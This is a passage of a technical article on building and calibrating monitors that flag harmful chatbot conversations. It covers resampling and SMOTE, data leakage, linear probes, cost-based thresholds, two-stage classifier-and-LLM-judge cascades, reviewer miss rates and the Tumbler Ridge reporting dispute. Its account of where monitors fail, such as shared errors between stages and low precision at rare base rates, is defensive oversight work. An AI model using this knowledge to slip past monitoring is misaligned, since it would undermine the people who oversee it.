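The inflated probabilities would also have led to bad decisions. A doctor who refers women for specialist surgery when their predicted risk is at least 30% accepts up to 2.3 unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. By that standard, referring nobody would have been better than using the resampled models at thresholds of 30% and above.

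Resampling had little chance to help in these simulations, because the researchers generated the outcomes with a logistic function and then fitted a logistic regression, so the model already had the right form. Decision trees and neural networks could benefit more from resampling.

### Other models on clinical data

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) compared resampled and original training data on ten clinical prediction tasks with 605,842 patients. Outcome rates ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%, and the models included logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix.

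Across 15 combinations of task and model, each with three resampling methods, resampling raised the ROC-AUC by at least 0.01 in only one of the 45 comparisons and never raised the PR-AUC. The median change in PR-AUC was −0.01 after undersampling or random oversampling and −0.03 after SMOTE.

The one improvement came from the largest data set, 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, of which 1.85% were dangerously low. Undersampling raised a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking probably got worse near the top, where reviewers would start. The Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Giving every reading a probability of 1.85% would have scored about 0.018.

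Resampling hurt ranking most when there were few cases to learn from or the model was very flexible. In a data set of 5,636 people with fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, the ROC-AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.73 to 0.65 after undersampling and to 0.62 after SMOTE, but stayed at 0.73 after random oversampling. In a search for undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE also reduced the ROC-AUC of AutoGluon, which automatically combines many models, from 0.84 to 0.73. A monitor built from 100 or 200 known failures is closer to the cardiovascular example than to the one with millions of blood-sugar readings.

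These experiments also help explain why the odds shift repairs some resampled models but not others. If balancing the training data has its full effect, a case the model scores at 0.5 has a true risk equal to the outcome rate. The next table gives the true risk at a score of 0.5, calculated from the calibration intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report.

| Task and model | Outcome rate | True risk at a score of 0.5 after random oversampling | After undersampling | After SMOTE |
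| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, gradient boosting | 4.0% | 4% | 3% | 14% |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | 29% | 4% | 41% |

Without resampling, the true risk at a score of 0.5 was between 45% and 51% for all four models. Undersampling shifted every model's scores by about as much as the odds correction assumes. SMOTE did so only for logistic regression, and it hardly shifted the model that predicted death within 48 hours. This fits the explanation that trees can separate synthetic cases from real ones. Applying the full odds correction to the 48-hour model after SMOTE would turn a true risk of 41% into a prediction of 4.6%.

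Trees can't isolate synthetic cases when there are very few features. A gradient boosting model of sepsis survival used only age, sex and the number of earlier episodes, so copied and synthetic patients looked like many real ones. All three resampling methods shifted the model's outputs by almost exactly the predicted amount.

### An improvement in tree models

Liu found better ranking after oversampling. He used random forests and gradient boosting on five data sets with 768 to 8,000 cases each, of which 1.4% to 35% were positive. The table averages the results over both types of model and all five data sets, and its last column is the expected calibration error (ECE).

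| Training | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.850 | 0.606 | 0.530 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.058 |
| Random oversampling | 0.863 | 0.610 | 0.545 | 0.064 |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.546 | 0.061 |
| Random undersampling | 0.839 | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.511 | 0.021 |

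SMOTE raised the ROC-AUC by 0.017, but class weights raised it by 0.011 without adding synthetic cases. The gain in PR-AUC was only 0.006. Choosing by F1 at the default threshold would have led to undersampling, which had the worst ranking and the worst probabilities.

SMOTE's advantage also disappeared after recalibration, when the ROC-AUC fell to 0.848. Platt scaling normally keeps the order of a model's scores, so most of this loss must come from something else. Part of it comes from holding back training data for calibration. In a separate control experiment, Liu found that this alone lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.011, while the whole procedure of SMOTE and Platt scaling lowered it by 0.038. He also pooled predictions from separately calibrated models, which can change how cases from different models rank against each other and may explain some of the remaining loss. A builder with plenty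 of labelled harmless conversations but few failures would face the same problem, because failures held back for calibration can't be used for training.

Liu recommends class weights over resampling when a builder needs good probabilities, because class weights raised the ECE only slightly. That advice may not apply to other models. Liu's random forests grew each tree until nearly every final group contained a single class, and a group of 20 harmless cases gives a probability of zero regardless of how much weight failures get. Logistic regression has no such groups, so class weights shift its probabilities as much as oversampling does.

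Liu's worst result was for undersampling on a data set with 34 positive cases among 2,417, where the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly, with an ECE of 0.397. But because both samples were balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed class mix. The changed class mix alone could explain an error this large. A model that learned only the class mix from balanced data would give every case a probability of 50%, and since the true rate was 1.4%, its ECE would be about 0.49.

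### Gains at the default threshold

Much of the support for SMOTE comes from measures that depend on a threshold, such as the popular G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity. In the earlier example with 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, the classifier trained on the natural mix flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5, so its G-mean is zero. Training on balanced classes raises the G-mean to √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89. Lowering the first classifier's threshold to 0.01 gives the same G-mean, but a study that keeps every threshold at 0.5 would make the whole improvement look like an effect of resampling.

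Intharah and colleagues collected 1,511 published comparisons between SMOTE and newer methods. In papers that proposed a new method, that method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. In independent studies, the gains shrink when the model is strong and the threshold is tuned. Intharah and colleagues conclude that neither kind of evidence shows the newer methods beating class weights or a tuned threshold with a strong model, though they accept that oversampling helps in some settings.

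Morales, Bru-Cordero and Martínez-López (2026) report good results from SMOTE in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*. Their data covered 10,185 babies in Medellín who weighed less than 2,500 grams at birth. They used logistic regression to predict which of these babies weighed less than 2,240 grams (24.8% did). With SMOTE, recall at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 22% to 63%, specificity fell from 97% to 70%, and the ROC-AUC rose from 0.624 to 0.726.

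The rise in ROC-AUC is hard to interpret. In one place, Morales and colleagues describe the baseline model as using the original definition of low birth weight, under 2,500 grams. Every baby in the data meets that definition, so it is unclear what the baseline was predicting. Class weights also gave a ROC-AUC of 0.726, so adding invented cases improved the ranking no more than class weights did.

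Morales and colleagues also conclude that balancing did not severely harm calibration, since the Brier score was 0.191 with SMOTE and 0.198 for the baseline. But predicting 24.8% for every baby would have scored 0.186, better than both. They report a calibration slope of 0.91 for SMOTE, close to the ideal of 1, but the main error that resampling causes is to raise every baby's log-odds by the same amount, which makes all the probabilities too high without changing the slope. The calibration intercept would have shown this shift, but the study doesn't report it. With an outcome rate near 25%, balancing would also cause a far smaller shift than it does for rare failures.

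### Recalibrating compared with never resampling

In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without SMOTE for predicting whether a stroke patient had taken more than 4.5 hours to reach hospital. They trained eight types of model on 1,377 patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, and tested them on 1,015 patients at another. They ran each type with 19 selected features and with all 36.

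Delay was the more common outcome, at 81% in the first hospital and 83% in the second, so SMOTE added synthetic patients who had arrived on time. The models then underestimated the risk of delay. With the selected features, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 after SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Predicting 83% for every patient would have scored 0.140. Recalibrating the SMOTE model with outcomes from the second hospital improved its score to 0.123, about the same as the model without SMOTE had achieved without recalibration.

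In 11 of the 16 pairs, ROC-AUC was higher without SMOTE. The exceptions were one gradient boosting pair, both support vector machine pairs and both neural network pairs. SMOTE raised the ROC-AUC of the neural networks from 0.710 to 0.725 with the selected features and from 0.659 to 0.706 with all 36. These were small networks with little training data, and even with SMOTE they ranked patients less well than logistic regression did without it. The gains may still reflect a real benefit for models that otherwise learn poorly from rare cases.

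Resampling could plausibly help neural networks because they learn from small batches of examples. If 1 example in 1,000 is a failure, only about 3% of batches of 32 contain one, so most training steps include no failures. Drawing more failures into each batch could make training steadier, although the network would still need recalibration afterwards.

Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) with several machine-learning methods. In these simulations, models trained without resampling were always calibrated at least as well as resampled models, and standard recalibration did not fully correct the resampled ones. This is compatible with the results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, whose one-constant correction worked but fixed only the average prediction.

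### Oversampling before splitting the data

Some impressive results for oversampling come from the common mistake described earlier, resampling before splitting the data. This causes leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into training.

Suppose someone building a monitor has 100 failures and 99,900 harmless conversations, copies each failure 999 times, and then puts a random 70% of the data into the training set and the rest into the test set. About 700 copies of each failure go into the training set and 300 into the test set. A model that has only memorised the training failures will flag every failure in the test set and none of the harmless conversations, which match nothing it has memorised. It will get a perfect test score but catch no new failures in deployment.

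SMOTE leaks too, though less obviously. Of the roughly 200 invented failures on each line between two real ones, about 140 end up in the training set, spaced on average less than 1% of the line's length apart. Nearly every invented failure in the test set is therefore almost identical to one in the training set. The test also provides little information about real failures, because only about 30 of its roughly 30,000 failures are real.

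Deleting the invented failures from the test set does not stop the leakage. Each real failure is the starting point for about 1,000 invented ones, so the training set still contains hundreds made from each real failure in the test set, some of them almost identical to it. The only remedy is to split the data first and then resample just the training part. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, the builder has to resample separately each time. Zeng and colleagues did this, and SMOTE still spoiled the probabilities of most of their models, because preventing leakage doesn't undo the change in class mix.

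Test data can leak into training even without resampling. If hundreds of users paste the same jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Conversations from the same account can be nearly as similar. The builder should keep all versions of one prompt, and all conversations from one account, on the same side of the split.

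### Embeddings and probes

These experiments used tables of measurements, mostly from patients. The rarest outcome had a rate of 1%, which is more common than most harmful outputs. Chatbot monitors work with text, often through embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of dimensions changes what SMOTE does.

A point halfway between two real conversations is closer, on average, to other conversations than a real one is. Suppose each feature is independent and normally distributed with variance V, and that failures and harmless conversations have the same distribution, so that no monitor could tell them apart. With d features, the average squared distance between two real conversations is 2Vd. A point halfway between two real failures has a variance of V/2 per feature, so its average squared distance from a new conversation is 1.5Vd, which makes the distance itself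 about 13% shorter.

With two features, this difference would be small compared with the random variation between distances. With 768 features, a common size for an embedding, distances between real conversations typically vary by only 2% to 3%. The nearest neighbour of almost any new conversation would be an invented failure, so a monitor that classifies conversations by their nearest neighbours would flag nearly all of them, even though the data contain no information about harm. The effect would be weaker in real embeddings because their features are correlated, but a builder should check for it before using SMOTE with any method based on distances.

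SMOTE may not affect a linear probe much. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and a linear one separates failures from harmless conversations with a flat boundary. SMOTE creates synthetic failures on the lines between real ones. If two real failures are on the same side of the boundary, every point between them is also on that side, and is no closer to the boundary than the nearer failure. A probe that separates the real training examples perfectly therefore already classifies the synthetic ones correctly. A support vector machine that maximizes the gap between the classes would choose the same boundary with or without them.

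Perfect separation is common when there are more features than examples. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can almost always separate 100 failures from 3,000 harmless conversations in the training data, even if the labels are random. SMOTE can still shift the boundary of a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because it increases the total weight of the failures, but class weights do that more simply.

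### Failures written by language models

A builder can ask a language model to write new harmful conversations instead of interpolating between embeddings. People can read these conversations and check them against the written definition of harm. The conversations can also cover a kind of failure the operator has never seen, which SMOTE can't do because it only mixes existing examples.

The main risk of training on machine-written failures is that the monitor learns to recognise their style. Suppose 90% of them contain a stylistic habit that appears in only 1% of real conversations, whether harmful or not. A monitor trained on these failures and on real harmless conversations learns to multiply the odds of harm by 90 when the habit is present and by 0.10 / 0.99, or about a tenth, when it is absent. Since 99% of real failures lack the habit, the monitor underestimates the odds of harm in almost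 all of them.

The builder can reduce this problem by having the same model write harmless conversations from similar prompts. If the habit is equally common in both classes, it no longer affects the odds. The builder can also train a simple classifier to distinguish machine-written failures from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the monitor could be relying on the same differences.

The detectors trained on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions may have failed on another benchmark for a similar reason. A monitor trained on machine-written failures therefore needs to be tested on real ones. The language model that writes the training failures should not see those test failures as examples to imitate, because its imitations would leak them into the training data. The odds shift is also unreliable here, because the share of each kind of harm in the synthetic data depends on what the builder asked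 for. The monitor's probabilities therefore need to be recalibrated on data with the natural class mix.

### Choosing a remedy

For most monitors, the sensible starting point is to train on the natural class mix and lower the threshold. The builder can then test whether anything else improves on that:

1. Split the labelled conversations by account and prompt before doing anything else, and put only real conversations in the test set.
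2. Train a model on the natural mix. Set its threshold on separate data so that the FPR is one that reviewers can handle.
3. Train the same model with class weights, and set its threshold to give the same FPR.
4. Try random oversampling, SMOTE or machine-written failures in the same way, changing only the training data.
5. Compare the recall of all the versions on the test set, and keep the simplest one unless another is clearly better.
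6. Recalibrate the chosen model on the natural mix if anyone will read its scores as probabilities.

The fifth step needs care because test sets contain so few failures. Suppose the original model catches 80 of 100 test failures and the oversampled model catches 84. If the oversampled model caught six failures that the original missed, and missed two that the original caught, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the difference comes from randomness in training, but it does not reduce the uncertainty caused by having so few test failures.

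Undersampling is useful when there are too many harmless conversations to train on. The variance of a weak signal's estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of failures and n₀ the number of harmless conversations. With 1,000 failures, keeping 1,000 harmless conversations gives twice the variance of keeping millions, while keeping 10,000 gives only 10% more. There is no reason to undersample until the classes are equal.

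Even 10,000 random harmless conversations may be too few for a monitor that needs a very low false positive rate (FPR). A type of harmless lookalike that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from such a sample. The builder can keep all the known lookalikes, undersample only the other harmless conversations, and weight each of those that remain by one over the fraction kept. This restores the natural mix in training, so the monitor's probabilities need no correction for the undersampling.

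Collecting more real failures is slower than any form of resampling, but it is the only remedy here that adds information about how the deployed system fails. To judge whether more would help, the builder can train once on half the failures and once on all of them. If recall at the same FPR is much higher when training on all of them, collecting more will probably raise it further.

Reviewers find failures faster with a working monitor, because its flags contain far more of them than the same amount of random traffic. The false flags are also useful, because they are harmless cases that the monitor misclassified. However, failures found this way resemble the ones the monitor already catches, so the builder also needs some from user reports and from conversations that scored just below the threshold.

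## Setting the threshold and organising review

A monitor with accurate probabilities needs a threshold well below 0.5. The operator can base the threshold on the harm each kind of mistake does, or on the number of flags reviewers can handle. The right choice also depends on what follows a flag, since a threshold that suits a review queue would be far too low for banning people.

### A threshold based on costs

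Suppose a conversation has a probability p of being a failure, a false flag costs F and a miss costs M. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the operator doesn't have to assign harm a monetary value. The 30% threshold for referring women with ovarian tumours follows the same rule.

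M should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. If half of all failures do their damage before a reviewer opens the conversation, a flag prevents half as much harm, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.4%.

Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but a rough ratio is sometimes enough. The single-signal monitor from earlier sections assigns a probability of 7.4% to conversations with the signal and 0.02% to those without it. At any ratio between about 13 and 4,900, it flags every conversation with the signal and no others. Most monitors produce finer scores, so the ratio matters more for them. An operator can still halve and double the ratio to see how much the flags change.

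The formula works only if the monitor's scores are real probabilities. If the builder had trained the same monitor on balanced classes and left the inflated scores uncorrected, conversations without the signal would score 16.8%, and a threshold of 0.2% would flag all traffic.

With a threshold of 0.2%, precision will be higher than 0.2%, because precision is the average probability of failure across all the conversations that the monitor flags. Only the least suspicious of them has a probability as low as 0.2%.

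### A threshold based on review capacity

Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers. If five people can each read 100 conversations a day, they can review the 500 highest-scored conversations out of a million, and the threshold is the 500th one's score. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as they rank the conversations well.

If reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring conversations each day, the threshold moves with the traffic and the number of flags stays at 500, whether the day contained 100 failures or 2,000. A fixed threshold would produce more flags on the day with 2,000 failures, but the reviewers would fall behind. The operator can keep the review load constant and still record the increase in flags by logging every conversation above a fixed score and sending only the top 500 to reviewers.

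The cost formula also shows whether reviewing 500 conversations is enough. Suppose the 500th conversation has a 5% probability of being a failure. An operator who stops there is acting as if a miss were only 19 times as bad as a false flag. If the operator believes a miss is 500 times as bad, the expected benefit of reading one more conversation is about 26 times its expected cost, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer.

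When a monitor covers several kinds of harm, reviewers should start with the conversations that rank highest on the probability of harm multiplied by how bad it would be to miss it. A conversation with a 1% chance of containing a murder plan should come before one with a 20% chance of containing an insult if missing the plan is more than 20 times as bad as missing the insult.

### A different threshold for each action

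OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, lists filtering content, sending a request for review and intervening with an account as possible uses of its harm scores. When a flag is false, some of these actions do much more damage than others. The ratios in this table are assumptions chosen to show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | Cost of a miss relative to a false flag | Threshold |
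| --- | --- | --- |
| Queueing a conversation for review | 500 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Blocking an answer | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Suspending an account | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A false flag in a review queue takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy. Wrongly blocking an answer immediately fails a user who did nothing wrong, without a person checking first. However, blocking can stop harm that a reviewer would discover too late. For instructions on making a nerve agent, the ratio of the harm a correct flag prevents to the harm a false one does could easily be higher for blocking than for review, and the threshold for blocking correspondingly lower.

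Wrongly suspending someone can cut them off from their work for days. Suspension usually follows a review, so the table's 50% threshold should apply to the probability after the reviewer has read the conversation. That probability might be 0.2% when the conversation enters the queue and 90%, or almost zero, after review.

An operator can also start with a mild penalty and increase it as evidence accumulates. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI will show a warning, remove the conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to closing the account or reporting the user to the authorities. A user who is wrongly flagged once loses access for a day, but repeated false flags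 could lead to the more severe penalties.

Reports to the police are the hardest case for the threshold formula. Suppose an attack does 100,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary police visit, and a report would prevent one planned attack in ten. A correct report then prevents, on average, 10,000 times as much harm as a false one causes, so the formula sets the threshold at a 0.01% chance that the person is planning an attack. Among people just above that threshold, police would visit 10,000 for each one planning an attack, and 100,000 for each attack prevented. The formula treats every false report as equally harmful. That assumption fails when there are thousands of false reports, because police have a limited number of officers and people may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them so readily.

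The type of evidence also matters. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation is at most a sign of violence that may never happen. When there is evidence that child abuse is ongoing, OpenAI sends supplementary reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects such reports, for priority handling.

### Checking flags in two stages

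An operator can get usable precision at a low base rate by running a second automated check on flagged outputs. A classifier that needs little compute scores all the traffic, and a slower, more accurate judge, usually a large language model, scores only what the classifier flagged. People then review the outputs that the judge also flags.

Suppose there are a million conversations, and 1 in 10,000 contains a harmful output. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags conversations for a judge, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and either 2% or 20% of the false ones.

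| | Failures | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Kept by a judge that passes 2% of false flags | 81 | 200 | 29% | 81% |
| Kept by a judge that passes 20% of false flags | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% | 81% |

The better judge cuts the review queue from 10,089 conversations to 281. At five minutes each, reading them takes 23 hours instead of 841. The judge processes only about 1% of the traffic, so the operator can afford a much more expensive model than if it had to process all of it.

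In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the two likelihood ratios multiply. The classifier raises the odds of failure by a factor of 90 (90% / 1%), and the judge raises them by a factor of 45 (90% / 2%). Together they turn odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 2.5. A judge that keeps 20% of false flags raises the odds by a factor of only 4.5.

Having a judge screen the conversations the classifier flags can only lower recall. Of the 19 failures that don't reach a reviewer, the judge rejected nine and the classifier never flagged the other ten. The nine are fairly easy to look for because they make up about one in 1,100 of the conversations the judge rejected. The ten make up about one in 99,000 of the unflagged conversations, so finding out how many there are takes a different kind of sample.

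### When both stages make the same mistakes

The difference between 29% and 3.9% comes from how many of the classifier's false flags the judge removes. The falsely flagged conversations are unusual. Most of them probably resemble failures, and whatever caused the classifier's errors may cause the judge to make the same ones. The judge's FPR on ordinary traffic therefore gives little indication of how many false flags it will remove.

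For example, suppose 1% of harmless conversations are lookalikes, such as a crime writer's questions about poisons. The classifier flags 80% of the lookalikes and 0.2% of the other harmless conversations, so its overall FPR is about 1%. The judge wrongly flags 25% of the lookalikes and 1.8% of the others, so its overall FPR is about 2%. About 8,000 of the classifier's 10,000 false flags are lookalikes, and the judge keeps 2,000 of those. It therefore keeps about 20% of all the false flags, while an operator who treated the stages as independent would expect it to keep 2%.

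To find the right figure, the operator should run the judge on a few hundred of the classifier's false flags. If the judge keeps many of them, it may do better when given information the classifier lacked, such as the account's history, the system's instructions or the rest of a long conversation. A different model given the same text and the same definition of harm may still wrongly flag the crime writer. The judge's input shouldn't include the classifier's score, because the score might sway its decision.

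Shared mistakes are less of a problem when the output is a real failure. If the classifier misses only failures that the judge would also miss, putting the classifier in front of the judge doesn't reduce recall.

### Precision in a study of psychological-risk detectors

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested a two-stage system at Microsoft. It looks for eight behaviours in a chatbot's replies that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as better than human relationships. The researchers stress that a single reply of this kind isn't evidence that anyone was harmed.

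The first stage is a linear classifier that works from an embedding of the reply. Its threshold was the highest that caught at least 90% of the positive cases in a development set. An LLM judge then examines the replies the classifier selected, and the system flags a reply only if both the classifier and the judge flag it. The researchers call this system a cascade. The table compares the cascade with the linear classifier at its own stricter threshold, a small neural network, and the judge alone. The held-out figures are averages over the eight behaviours.

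| Detector | Precision on held-out data | Recall on held-out data | Precision on delusion-related conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 76.3% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Neural network | 79.6% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| LLM judge | 80.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 76.1% | 96.6% |

The last column comes from 177 chatbot replies in real conversations with signs of delusion. People checked the 91 combinations of a reply and a behaviour that at least one detector flagged, but not the rest, so recall on this data set is unknown.

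On the held-out data, the cascade's recall was only 1.8 percentage points lower than the judge's. If the classifier had missed 10% of cases at random, the cascade's recall would have been about 70% instead of 76%. Either the classifier's recall was above 90% on this data, or it mostly missed replies that the judge would have missed too.

Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from the judge, but the cascade was more precise than the judge alone, probably because the classifier and the judge make different mistakes. On conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a physical body. Many of the flagged replies contained role-play actions written between asterisks. The classifier, whose training data had excluded role-play, flagged fewer of these replies. The researchers could not tell how many of the judge's flags were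 wrong.

On the Replika conversations, the cascade's precision was 76.3%, about double the linear classifier's 38.1% but well below the cascade's 96.6% on the other data set. The Replika estimates come from 100 hand-checked flags and have wide confidence intervals.

Precision is likely to be lower still in ordinary traffic, where the target behaviours are rarer than in either data set. If the behaviours were ten times rarer than in the delusion-related conversations, and recall and FPR stayed the same, the cascade's precision would fall from 96.6% to 74% and the linear classifier's from 65.6% to 16%.

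Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detectors on about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot conversations, but did not measure precision there. The classifier cut calls to the judge by 97.1%, compared with 73% on the held-out data, because few replies in ordinary traffic look suspicious. The cascade flagged 1.5% of the replies and the judge alone only 0.4%, which is puzzling because the cascade flags a reply only if the judge agrees.

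### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for CSAM in images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. Its risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first, according to Kumari in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool but found roughly the same number of abusive ones.

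If the number found stays the same and the number flagged falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of

1 / 0.52 = 1.92

This matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Neither tool's precision can be worked out from this, except that the old tool's cannot have been above 52%, since the new one's would then exceed 100%. The next table shows two possibilities, each assuming 1,000 flags from the old tool.

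| Abusive images found | Old precision | New precision | False flags, old and new | Fall in false flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.9% | 990 and 510 | 48% |
| 400 | 40% | 77% | 600 and 120 | 80% |

The new classifier saves reviewers time and falsely flags fewer people, but reviewers would still see the same number of abusive images.

Reports differ on where the figures came from. Newsroom America describes an OpenAI estimate on user-uploaded images, and Kumari also attributes the figures to internal evaluations, but The Indian Express (2026) reports that they came from early testing with partners. If the estimate is OpenAI's own, another company with different images could see a larger or smaller improvement.

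Newsroom America reports three more results from partners, each measuring something different. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This is the precision for the highest scores only, and lower-scoring flags are probably wrong more often. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The rest may have been false flags, or real violations that the company handled in another way. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is the recall for one type of material and does not measure how many flags are false.

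### What reviewers miss

So far, we have assumed that reviewers recognise every failure they read. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

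Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

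Neither experiment tested people who monitor AI systems. Reading a conversation differs from searching an image, especially if the flag comes with a reason, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The research Axelsson cited on people losing faith in alarms did not involve AI monitoring either.

If the figures from the image search did apply, the two-stage system would find more failures than the one-stage system. The judge discards nine failures, but reviewers would catch more of the rest. If reviewers get the classifier's flags directly, 0.9% of the conversations in their queue are failures. They would miss 30% of these, reducing recall from 90% to 63%. After the better judge, 29% of the queue are failures, and reviewers would miss between 7% and 16% of them, giving a recall of 68% to 75%.

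Reviewers also confirm some false flags. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags in the queue of 10,089, they would add about 100 harmless conversations to the 63 failures they recognised, and most of the people facing suspension would have done nothing wrong. In the queue of 281, the same error rate would add only two harmless conversations.

An operator can measure how often reviewers miss failures by mixing known ones into the queue without marking them. If reviewers pass 15 of 50 as harmless, their miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 44%. Adding these cases also makes failures less rare in the queue, which may help keep reviewers attentive. The operator has to remove the added cases before counting failures.

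### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 for describing scenarios of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, which cites anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

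The monitor had flagged the conversations and people had read them, but OpenAI did not report them because it decided they fell below its threshold for reporting. That threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company defended a high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting raises privacy concerns.

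Canadian ministers found that response inadequate and pressed OpenAI to report more. The company told them in a letter that it had already relaxed its referral criteria months earlier, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT even when violence may be imminent. Under the new criteria, it would refer the banned account to the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The ban had also been ineffective because the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named the shooter, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

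Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter approach to lead to more wrongful flags. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he points to parents who got into trouble over a photo of their child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He argues that any such system needs a threshold for deciding whether a person is role-playing, describing a fantasy or serious. He does not object to monitoring in principle, but he thinks society should regulate it rather than leave the decision to companies.

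Both sides can be right, because one is judging a single case and the other is judging a rule. Criteria that would have caught this user are easy to find now that everyone knows what happened, but that doesn't show how many other people the same criteria would catch. Suppose 10,000 banned accounts a year contain similar material and two of their owners are planning an attack. If reviewers refer both of them and 5% of the others, police receive about 500 reports about people who are not planning an attack, or about 250 for each person who is.

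Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do with a report. They can compare it with information that OpenAI doesn't have. Castanet notes that police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and a violent conversation means more when it comes from someone they already know. Checking police records would harm an innocent person far less than sending officers to their door. But the earlier visits didn't prevent the attack, so one more report might not have either.

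OpenAI has promised to work on transparency about its reports to law enforcement. The most useful figures would be the number of people it refers and how many of them police judge to be a real threat. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A law that punished companies for missed reports but not for unnecessary ones would give them a reason to report almost every doubtful case.

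## Estimating how often the system fails

The share of conversations that a monitor flags is a poor measure of how often the system fails, because it depends partly on the monitor's threshold. Changing the threshold can double the flag rate even if the system stays the same. To estimate the failure rate from the flag rate, an operator has to subtract the false flags and add the failures that the monitor missed.

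### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If b is the failure rate, r the recall and f the FPR, then

flag rate = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) solved this equation for b to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Since f is one minus the specificity, the solution is

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

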